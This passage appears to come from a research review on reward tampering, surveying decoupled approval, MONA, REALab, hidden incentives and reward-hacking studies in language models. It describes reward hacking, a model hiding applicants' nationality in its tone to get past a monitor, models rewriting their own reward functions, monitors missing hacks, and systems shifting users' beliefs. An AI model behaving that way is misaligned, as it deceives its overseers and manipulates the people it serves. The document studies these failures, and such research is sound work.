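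Uesato and colleagues also tried leaving the incentive in place and punishing tampering. They trained a detector that caught every tampering episode from a standard agent that was not in its training data. They then trained a new agent that was penalised whenever the detector fired. This agent eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. A detector's success on existing agents is therefore poor evidence that it will work on an agent trained against it.

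Each figure is an average over two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes. The standard agents' tampering rates varied by 20% across three runs, but the other agents' rates varied by less than 3% between runs. The reductions from decoupling are several times larger than that, so decoupling very probably does reduce tampering in Unlock Door. But two runs would probably miss a failure that occurs in, say, one training run out of twenty, and testing the same two trained policies for more episodes would not help. A separate experiment covered many more environments, using 1,000 randomly generated ones, but each had only ten states and four actions. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in all of them, compared with 35% for ordinary approval.

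The assumption behind the proof does not hold in the REALab tasks, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. So the Unlock Door result is evidence that the method tolerates some violation of the assumption, which the theorem could not establish. There appears to be no independent replication. Kumar and colleagues built REALab on an internal DeepMind simulator, so another group would probably have to rebuild the environment first.

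### MONA's theorem

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) combines short-sighted training with far-sighted scores, as decoupled approval does, but it gives feedback on the action the agent actually takes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025, *MONA*) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy gets a high reward through at least two steps, all of them necessary. For example, an agent might block a camera at one step and collect unearned reward at the next.

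Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first of those steps with the reward that arrives later. Under MONA, the agent chooses its action at step i to maximise only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for that step and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. Blocking the camera earns nothing unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The overseer doesn't need to recognise it as the start of a hack.

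Farquhar and colleagues prove that when such an agent acts, it has an instrumental control incentive on the immediate reward, the approval and the state that its action immediately produces, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control the later states and rewards too.

The proof applies the path criterion. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, a chain of arrows runs from the action through every later state to the later rewards, which all count towards the agent's utility. In MONA's diagram, later rewards do not count towards the utility of the present action, and no arrow leads from later states to the approval. The negative half of the theorem, that the incentive is absent under MONA, therefore holds for any system that fits the diagram. The criterion does not establish the positive half, that the incentive is present under ordinary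 reinforcement learning, because a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

The diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval. This is an assumption about the overseer, and it holds if the overseer scores the action without using what happened afterwards.

Even when the diagram is right, the theorem doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the first step of a hack may happen to score well on its own. A perfectly myopic agent would then take that step, and might afterwards be able to complete the hack. They think this is much less dangerous than an agent that searches for hacks, and unlikely to produce elaborate ones.

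### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both agents the same feedback in each. The only difference was whether training used later rewards to reinforce earlier steps, so the comparison isolates the change the theorem is about.

In the first environment, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for each problem, and another model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and was rewarded according to the share of those tests the program passed. Writing weak tests counts as tampering here, because the model is shaping the process that will score its program.

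After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Each method had ten training runs. Both models tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them. The researchers had to prompt the model to behave like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they believe this affected what it explored.

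The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan using only its own rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

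The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone when the applicant was English, and to use that tone when making its decision. The MONA model's score reached roughly 0.4 and stayed there. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' nationalities, the first model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The researchers did five training runs with each method.

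This is strong evidence that the ordinary model used nationality and the MONA model didn't, but weaker evidence about evading oversight. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model was disinclined to mention nationality even before training. If so, the monitor didn't cause the model to hide the information. The environment is also only loosely about tampering, since the model gets information past a monitor without altering the monitor or the correct answers.

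The third environment, Camera Dropbox, involves tampering with a sensor. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But it can push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both. Farquhar and colleagues kept the approval the same and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The agent delivered one box when it optimised a single step, but blocked the camera when the horizon was long enough.

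The overseer in this environment was close to ideal, because the researchers calculated its scores from a policy that already did the task as intended. When they added random noise to the scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. But in a real application, the designer wouldn't know in advance which horizons those were.

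MONA could have prevented hacking in these experiments either by removing the reward for it or just by keeping the agent from ever discovering the hack. To separate these explanations, Farquhar and colleagues took a neural network that always blocked the camera and continued its training with MONA. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in all three runs. Since it was already hacking when the MONA training began, this result is good evidence that the change in incentives matters.

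These results do not show how often ordinary reinforcement learning would produce hacking in environments that nobody had designed for that purpose. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders sometimes tried colluding but never settled on it, and ended up behaving much as they did under MONA. With no hack to prevent, the auction could not test MONA, so the researchers reasonably left it out of their main results. The three remaining environments are therefore all ones in which ordinary reinforcement learning does produce hacking.

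### A follow-up in 2026

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published result for neural networks and tried replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one. Heath calculated from the original team's released data that the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not retrain the neural networks at full scale, so the check confirms the reported numbers but does not show that new training runs would give the same result.

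The learned overseer used two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval score was the difference between the two. In the best run with a calibrated learned overseer, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of hacking in this run, whereas its absence in the original MONA agent is informative because that agent almost always completed the task.

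The setup also did not test the hardest case for MONA, which is supposed to work even when the overseer cannot recognise a hack, because one of the classifiers had learned from examples of hacking. It is still an open question whether a realistic overseer can give useful approval without bringing the incentive back.

### An incentive hidden in the learning algorithm

A design can pass the path test and still teach an agent to tamper. Uesato and colleagues found this in the Q-learning version of their own method, decoupled approval. The agent estimates each action's value and updates the estimate for whichever action it queries. The updates need a correction, called importance sampling, that makes them larger when the agent was unlikely to query that action. Without this correction, the agent often learns to tamper, even though its query has no causal effect on the corruption.

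The cause is that the policy changes during training, and it influences both the action and the query. Take the two-action environment again, and suppose that the agent spends half its training in a phase where it tampers 90% of the time and half in a phase where it tampers 10% of the time. The average corruption is 9 in the first phase and 1 in the second. Working beats tampering by one point in both phases, as the proof requires:

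| | Mostly tampering | Mostly working | Average over all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for queries about working | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Score for queries about tampering | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

Yet the overall averages favour tampering, because nine out of ten queries about tampering come from the high-corruption phase and nine out of ten about working come from the low-corruption phase. The correction weights both phases equally for each action, which makes the averages 6 for working and 5 for tampering.

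Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times in this environment from random starting values. With the correction, the agent's estimates favoured working during more than 80% of training steps in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval. In Unlock Door, omitting the correction raised the tampering rate from 12% to 19%.

A diagram of a single training step would not show this problem, because the query and the action are independent once the policy is fixed. Anyone checking whether a design is incentive-free therefore needs to examine the update rule over all of training. They also need to confirm that the code includes every correction the proof relies on.

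### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA's theorem fails if the approval contains information about what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan applications. They had a frozen copy of the language model, which no longer learned, make the decision on the rewritten application, instead of asking a model to rate the rewrite. They then used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval for the rewrite.

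In this design, the agent cannot coordinate with its future self, but it can still influence the frozen copy. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite, the copy responded to the tone, and the approval went up. The diagram now has a path from the rewrite through the copy's decision to the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval scores by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. The overseer could instead predict how useful the action will be without seeing what the agent does next, which is less restrictive and, in their view, still quite safe. A prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary, expect it to lead to a high reward and bid up the summary's score. The overseer would then reward the hack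 without understanding it. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores the action by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Anyone who claims that a system uses MONA should therefore specify what information went into the approval scores.

### Tampering within a single step

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. In the programming environment, the model could also read its tests at the second step and write a program that returns the expected answers. That hack needs no preparation, so MONA doesn't discourage it.

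How much this matters depends on what counts as a step. If each step is a single key press, few hacks fit inside one. If a step is an instruction such as "reorganise the accounts department", it might contain an entire tampering scheme. The same proof holds in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know the step size to judge the theorem's practical value. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

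Decoupled approval protects against some single-step tampering, but not fully against what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the scores of queries about themselves. Suppose a query about working scores 1 whether or not the agent tampers, while a query about tampering scores 10 if the agent tampers at that step and 0 otherwise. If the agent tampers with probability p, its queries about tampering score 10p on average. Training therefore discourages tampering when p is below 10% and encourages it above that.

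Decoupling still helps, because an ordinary approval agent would get the full 10 points every time it tampered. But the protection now depends on how often the agent tampers to begin with. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker form of their guarantees might hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

### Incentives that move to people's beliefs

Removing the incentive to tamper with one variable can leave an incentive to tamper with another, such as the beliefs of the people who give feedback. Belief tampering means changing those people's beliefs in ways the designer did not intend, so that they sincerely give different feedback.

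The direct learning agent maximises the reward function that the user intends. The argument that it has no incentive to corrupt its evidence assumes that the user's intentions are fixed. If the agent can change the user's beliefs, and those beliefs affect what the user wants, the diagram needs a path from the agent's actions through those beliefs to its reward. In the gridworld, an agent that convinced the user that rocks were precious could earn two points per step for two rocks instead of one for the diamond, and the user's feedback would still be honest.

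Other designs differ in how well they cope with changeable beliefs:

- **The change-planning agent** already has an incentive to preserve its current reward function. If the user corrects that function after learning something new, the agent has a reason to keep the user from learning it.
- **The change-ignoring agent** scores the future with its present reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the beliefs that would shape a later one.
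- **The counterfactual agent** has to predict what the user would have come to believe under the harmless policy. That is much harder than predicting how a tile resets two numbers.
- **A decoupled approval agent** gains nothing by putting the supervisor in a generous mood that raises all scores equally. But if it convinces the supervisor that one kind of action is good, later queries about that action will score higher, which violates the assumption of query-independent corruption.
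- **A MONA agent** has no incentive to prepare the overseer's beliefs for later steps, but it still has one to make its current action look good.

A designer could remove an agent's incentive to persuade people by using their feedback only to train a new agent. But the new agent would still learn from feedback shaped by any false beliefs the first one had left behind.

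## Why a policy with a tampering incentive may not tamper

An agent trained in a setup that provably rewards tampering may still not tamper. The standard agents in REALab's Unlock Door task had a clear tampering incentive, yet they did not tamper in 22% of their episodes. In other setups, agents with such an incentive tamper much less often.

An incentive leads to tampering only if four conditions hold. The policy must be able to tamper, and it must sometimes do so during training. Training must then reinforce the actions that made the tampering possible, and the policy must come to favour tampering over other ways of getting reward. If any of these conditions fails, the policy will tamper only by accident, even though the proof that tampering would increase reward is still correct.

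### From opportunity to habit

The gridworld shows how each of these conditions can fail. Suppose the user has corrected the reward settings, and the diamond is in the goal area earning 1 point per step. The agent could raise this to 2 by flipping the rock setting and pushing in a rock. But flipping the setting alone adds nothing, and pushing in a rock alone lowers the reward to 0. An agent that hasn't learned to push a rock around the wall can't get the extra point.

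Now suppose the agent can do both things but rarely does. It flips the setting in 1% of episodes and delivers a rock in 1%, independently, so both happen in about one episode in 10,000. In a training run of 10,000 episodes, the chance that they never happen together is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

In a run of 100,000 episodes, that chance falls to about 0.005%.

Policy-gradient methods reinforce only what the policy does, and one episode in which it tampers by chance is rarely enough to teach it to tamper. Suppose a policy chooses between two options and picks the more rewarding one with probability p. The average update towards that option is proportional to p(1 − p)Δ, where Δ is the difference in reward. When p is 0.1%, the update is about 250 times smaller than when p is 50%. A large incentive to tamper can therefore have almost no effect on training for a long time if the policy rarely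 tampers.

The agent may also learn not to tamper because the reward comes too late. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. In the earlier comparison of plans, tampering took 30 steps to prepare and then earned 3 points per step, while an agent that didn't tamper could earn at most 1 point per step from the start. In an endless episode, tampering is certain to be the better plan only if 3γ³⁰ is greater than 1, which means γ must be above about 0.964. If γ is 0.99, tampering is worth more than twice the most an agent could earn without it, but if γ is 0.9, it is worth only about an eighth as much. The algorithm could therefore teach the agent to leave the tiles alone even though tampering earns more in total before discounting.

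### A reversed reward that made little difference

The loan experiment run by Farquhar and colleagues suggests that a language model's habits can outweigh an incentive. The sign of the monitor score was accidentally reversed, so mentioning nationality openly would have earned the monitor's bonus and also helped the decision step. The ordinary model still hid nationality in its tone.

The researchers' explanation is that an existing reluctance shaped what the model explored. This fits the arithmetic above, since training can do little to reinforce a sentence that the model almost never writes. Also, once the tone of the rewrite conveyed the information, stating it openly could add little beyond the monitor's bonus.

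This was one unplanned experiment, and the explanation is a conjecture. A good test would be to repeat the reversed training with a model that already mentions nationality often. Still, the result shows that a model does not always learn an act that its training rewards. This is only partly reassuring, because the model did learn to use nationality by another route. Someone predicting its behaviour from the rewards could have been right that it would use nationality but wrong that it would do so openly.

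### Incentives that a learning algorithm hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms for distinguishing an incentive from the behaviour it favours. An incentive is *present* to the extent that a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. A *hidden* incentive is present but not revealed.

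Krueger and colleagues studied learners that change their own future inputs. For example, a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by driving away users who are hard to predict. If it doesn't, the incentive may be hidden from it, or it may have lacked the capacity, training or luck to learn to do so. To tell these explanations apart, they built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

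In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now, but it makes the next step easier because the other number will then be exactly zero.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The agent receives these rewards:

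| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent myopically, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failure because it represents any act, such as blocking a camera, that gives up reward now to change later conditions.

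Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learners learn. They used population-based training, which runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and penalties stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed the tests. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates. That learner scores well because it benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so the outer process copies it.

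Agents can fail without meta-learning too. Krueger and colleagues ran a myopic Q-learning agent five times, and in three runs it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. If cooperation and defection were equally common as the previous move, the agent would estimate the value of defecting at 0 and of cooperating at −0.5. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so its estimates mix the effect of the current move with that of the previous one. The Q-learning version of decoupled approval has a similar fault without its correction.

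These results make it harder to separate an absent incentive from a hidden one. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, myopic training hides the long-term incentive but does not remove it. MONA's theorem counts the same kind of incentive as absent, because the agent's utility includes only the reward that trains the current action. Both descriptions are correct by their own definitions, but the difference matters in practice when someone adds a step that the diagram did not include. For example, a developer who trains several myopic agents and keeps the one with the highest total reward has added a weak version of the outer process.

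A remedy called context swapping moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. It reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although agents in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where each recommendation increased users' interest in its topic and changed who kept using the service.

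In that simulation, population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed users' interests faster and further. This happened only among recommenders above 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. A developer who had tested only weak recommenders would have concluded that the incentive was harmless. However, accuracy doesn't measure skill alone, because changing users also makes them easier to predict.

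### Whether agents trained on reward come to seek it

Turner (2022) challenges the inference from incentive to behaviour more broadly in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents that are mainly reward optimizers.

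His argument starts from the fact that reward makes a neural network more likely to take certain actions in certain situations. If an AI earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Those computations may have had nothing to do with reward, in which case training has not strengthened a tendency to seek it.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach an optimal policy, but Turner replies that their conditions fail in practice. A real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so it has to leave some actions untried. If it never tries tampering, it gets no reinforcement for it.

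Turner also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward optimizers. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but most people don't aim to do that.

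Suppose an agent already aims to get rubbish into bins and is capable enough to foresee the effects of its own training. It can predict that pressing its reward button would reinforce button-pressing, so that less rubbish would end up in bins. Its existing aim therefore gives it a reason not to press the button.

In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human feedback,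 which can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out what the human will rate most highly.

Other participants defended parts of Turner's position. Steve Byrnes pointed out that if reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, an agent might learn to aim at either or both, and might then avoid experiences that would change its aims. He said training could even produce a policy that earns slightly less reward if other features of the training method favour it. But Byrnes would have softened the conclusion to say that the agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. Richard Ngo noted that an agent could learn other goals before training converges, even if it doesn't deliberately avoid any experiences.

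Whether a policy acts on a tampering incentive depends largely on the kind of agent. In a note added in 2023, Turner says the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without building a model of the environment to plan with. One commenter objected that an agent that can predict the effects of its own training could probably predict reward too, and would pursue it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum question, reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's view for a broad range of algorithms, and asks whether anyone has proofs or experiments that settle the matter.

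Turner is right that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. But Christiano's objection is hard to answer when reward and the intended task often diverge in training, as they do when there is a tampering incentive. Turner also acknowledges that an agent might press the reward button early on, while exploring, and become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can model what pressing it would do.

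An agent can also tamper without being a reward optimizer. The ordinary approval agents in Unlock Door did not seek out registers, but they still tampered because training had reinforced a profitable throw. If Turner is right, an agent is less likely to seek out new ways to tamper, but his argument gives much less reason to rule out a tampering habit that training has directly reinforced.

### What agents did when exploitation paid

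Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a case where exploration was easy. The agents were small neural networks that had to find a key and open a door in a gridworld. Besides the task reward, they received a bonus for reducing four "needs" by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. An automated search had chosen the details of this bonus to help agents learn.

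Metoyer then let a previously useless action reset all four needs to zero. Using this action tampers with the reward's input, since the agent gets the bonus without doing what the bonus was meant to encourage. The bonus equals the fall in a weighted sum of squared needs. Each need starts at 0.5 and the weights add up to about 2.56, so pressing reset at the first step gives a bonus of about 2.56 × 0.5² = 0.64. Because this bonus is positive, Metoyer publicly predicted, before training any agent with the reset, that learning would collapse.

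All 20 agents without a working reset learned the task, compared with 4 of the 20 with one. The average success rate over training was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. Tampering brought in very little extra reward. Agents with the reset collected an average bonus of 0.637 per episode, and those without it collected 0.592. An optimal agent would have pressed reset once and then solved the task, earning the ordinary reward as well. Most of the agents trained with the reset gave up the larger task reward for the smaller bonus, probably because the reset also used up the bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, which would have guided them to the solution.

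Late in training, the agents pressed reset on 7.9% of steps, compared with 0.004% when the action did nothing. The first press collects nearly all of the available bonus, so an agent can benefit from reset without pressing it often. The agents were therefore not necessarily avoiding reset, even though a policy choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14.3% of steps. Metoyer treats the fall in task success as better evidence than the number of presses. Anyone measuring tampering should also ask how often an agent needs to tamper to benefit.

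In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model with openly available parameters, on coding tasks that all allowed reward hacking, meaning the model could earn reward by exploiting the tests. They then tested it on new tasks from Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where the tests contradict the task description, so a program can pass only by cheating. The model's hack rate on these tasks rose from 3% before the training to 38% after it.

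On Impossible-SWEbench, a similar set of tasks based on repairing existing software, the rate rose only slightly. So even a model trained where every task could be hacked did not hack most of the new tasks. These rates don't show which condition failed, since the model may never have fully learned to hack, or the habit may not have carried over to new tasks. The rates may also include hacks that don't involve tampering, such as a program that handles the tests as special cases but leaves them unchanged.

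Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether prior training in good conduct would stop the model from acting on the incentive. They first trained copies of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation, but these copies still learned to hack the coding tasks. Rewarding them for following the constitution on separate questions, which made up about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce the hacking.

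In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the copies trained on the constitution did so for 60%. By 120 steps the copies had reached about the same rate as the original, so their earlier training had delayed the rewarded behaviour but not prevented it.

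That differs from the loan experiment, where the model remained reluctant to mention nationality even when training rewarded it for doing so. A plausible explanation is that the untrained gpt-oss-20b already hacked 3% of the coding tasks and answered 8% of the disguised harmful requests, so training had examples to reinforce from the start. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and Khursheed and colleagues caution that they used one fairly small model and deliberately artificial rewards.

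### What a presence finding supports

When a tampering incentive has been demonstrated, training will push the policy towards tampering if the policy can tamper, it does so often enough in training, and the algorithm credits the actions responsible. We can be most confident in this prediction when tampering takes a single action that is rewarded immediately, as in Metoyer's gridworld. We should be much less confident when tampering takes several unlikely steps, or when the model starts with a strong tendency to do something else. In either case, we can't infer from the incentive alone how often the policy will tamper. Anyone judging such a prediction should ask how often the policy tampered before and during training, and how the algorithm assigns credit for delayed rewards.

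A finding that a trained policy did not tamper despite an incentive applies only to the policy as tested. More capable training can change the result even with the same reward. Longer runs make rare combinations of actions more likely to occur, and a better starting model may complete in one attempt a scheme that a weaker one would never complete. In the loan experiment, the ordinary model first learned a hack that needed little coordination between its two steps, and only later in training found a better hack that needed the steps to be coordinated. A language model's earlier training data may also have included text about reward, so it could already have reward-related computations for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner says he had not yet analysed how starting from such a model changes his argument.

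Greater capability could also make tampering less likely, if an agent understands its training well enough to protect the aims it already has. Turner expects this of most aims, but he supports the claim with reasoning rather than an experiment. Protecting existing aims can prevent tampering only if those aims formed before the agent learned to tamper. A developer who relies on an agent's record of not tampering should therefore test it again whenever it gets more training, a longer horizon or a new selection step.

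The tests also have to be able to detect tampering. Khursheed and colleagues gave records of hacks to three language-model monitors, each set to raise false alarms on 2% of honest attempts. On Impossible-SWEbench, all three caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, apparently because the constitution-trained models hacked tasks where cheating was harder to spot. A fall in detected tampering can therefore mean that the remaining tampering is harder to detect.

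## How a policy trained without a tampering incentive can still tamper

If tampering earns no reward during training, training cannot reinforce it directly. But the trained policy may still tamper. It may disturb its reward process by accident, extend a habit that training rewarded, pick up the tendency from its training data, or pursue a learned goal that tampering serves. The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others, and much of it comes from policies that had already earned reward for something close to tampering.

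### Where the incentive was missing

A tampering incentive can be missing from the environment in which researchers test a policy, from its last stage of training, or from its whole training history. The difference matters most for language models, which developers usually train first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then with one or more rounds of reinforcement learning. A proof about decoupled approval or MONA covers only the stage that uses the method.

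Suppose an agent learns to step on the setting tiles during a long first stage of training in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The designer then disconnects the tiles and continues training. Stepping on a tile no longer earns anything, so the second stage has no tampering incentive. But the average policy-gradient update is proportional to the difference in reward between stepping on a tile and not stepping on it. If that difference is zero, the average update is also zero, so the second stage neither teaches tampering nor removes it. The agent finishes the stage with roughly the same habit of stepping on the tiles as when it started.

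If stepping on a tile requires a detour, the difference is slightly negative and training does weaken the habit. This takes a long time if the agent rarely tampers, because rare actions produce small updates.

Further training without a tampering incentive can remove an old tampering habit under the right conditions. In Camera Dropbox, a neural network that had learned to always block the camera unlearned this during further training with MONA. This training used the same environment where the network had learned the hack, and the overseer's approval favoured the intended behaviour. A developer can't count on both conditions when the habit might appear in situations that the later training doesn't include.

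If a policy was rewarded for tampering in an earlier stage of training and still tampers after a final stage with no tampering incentive, we learn that the final stage was not enough to prevent tampering. This is much weaker evidence about a policy that never had a tampering incentive at any stage.

### Accidents and indifference

Most designs that remove the tampering incentive stop an agent from trying to influence its reward process, but don't make it try to avoid influencing it. If a tile that changes a reward setting lies in the agent's path, the agent has no reason to step around it.

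A designer could instead penalise the agent for changing the reward settings from what they would have been if it had done nothing. This agent would walk around the tile. It would also avoid the user, because visiting the user corrects the settings, and the penalty applies to any change, including a correction. An agent that tries not to influence the settings still has an incentive to control them, so this remedy loses the property that the original design was meant to have.

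Indifference is less worrying if tampering takes effort. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a MONA agent has no reason to learn opaque strategies, because they bring no extra approval or reward and probably have extra downsides. In Camera Dropbox, for example, the agent loses 0.01 points at every step, so a three-step detour to block the camera would lose it 0.03 points. An agent that gained nothing from the detour would do better to skip it. This argument works for elaborate schemes, but not when tampering lies on the shortest route or when the careful way of doing the task is slower.

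The best evidence for accidental tampering is the REALab agent with secure reward, which still crossed the tampering threshold in 6% of episodes. Moving a register never increased this agent's reward during training, so the result counts against the claim that a policy trained entirely without a tampering incentive will leave its reward process alone. But the tampering came from clumsy collisions in a room full of loose blocks, and the rate would presumably differ in another room. The result gives no reason to expect such a policy to seek out ways to tamper.

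When people provide the feedback, a system can disturb the reward process just by talking to them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the person's "cognitive state" change at every step. This state covers everything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on which cognitive state the person judges it from.

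In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next one at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, as a recommender system does when it learns from clicks. Showing him a conspiracy theory at each of ten steps scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points. If doing nothing scores zero, the system does much better by changing Bob, so it has an ordinary tampering incentive.

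One remedy is to score every step by Bob's initial preferences. Changing his preferences then can't raise the score, and a system that starts with Bob in his natural state doesn't influence him. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer measures his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

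They count lock-in among the incentives for influence, but this example does not meet the definition of an instrumental control incentive. The system's utility uses Bob's initial preferences, not his later ones, so its actions cannot affect its utility by changing his later preferences. The system shows him conspiracy theories because his initial preferences reward that directly, and the change in his later preferences is a side effect. A reviewer who checked only for an instrumental control incentive would correctly report no incentive to control Bob's later preferences, even though the best policy determines them completely.

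This can become reward tampering if the developer collects feedback more than once. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, which Charlie might otherwise have come to question. If the developer later asked Charlie for new ratings to train the next version, the first version would have influenced those ratings, even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

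These examples are about optimal policies in small models, so they prove that this kind of influence is possible but not that it is common. The influence in them comes from doing the rewarded task well, so better training would make it more reliable. Such training might reduce the collisions in REALab, but it would make a system better at showing Bob what he had initially asked for.

### Habits that spread from rewarded gaming

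Many kinds of gaming involve the same steps. The model works out how the task is scored, finds a gap between the score and what the designer wanted, and exploits it. If training rewards these steps in one environment, the model may be more likely to take them in another where it can raise its score by editing its own reward function.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of environments that became progressively easier to game. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward functions, although nobody had trained them to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies, reports that the models tampered in fewer than 1% of cases in environments not used in training. Neither retraining the models not to game their environments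 nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

Whether this counts as tampering without an incentive depends on how broadly we define the incentive. Rewriting the reward function was never rewarded in training, but gaming was rewarded throughout the series. The experiment is good evidence against the argument that a model won't tamper in a particular way because that kind of tampering was never rewarded, but it isn't evidence about a model that was never rewarded for gaming at all.

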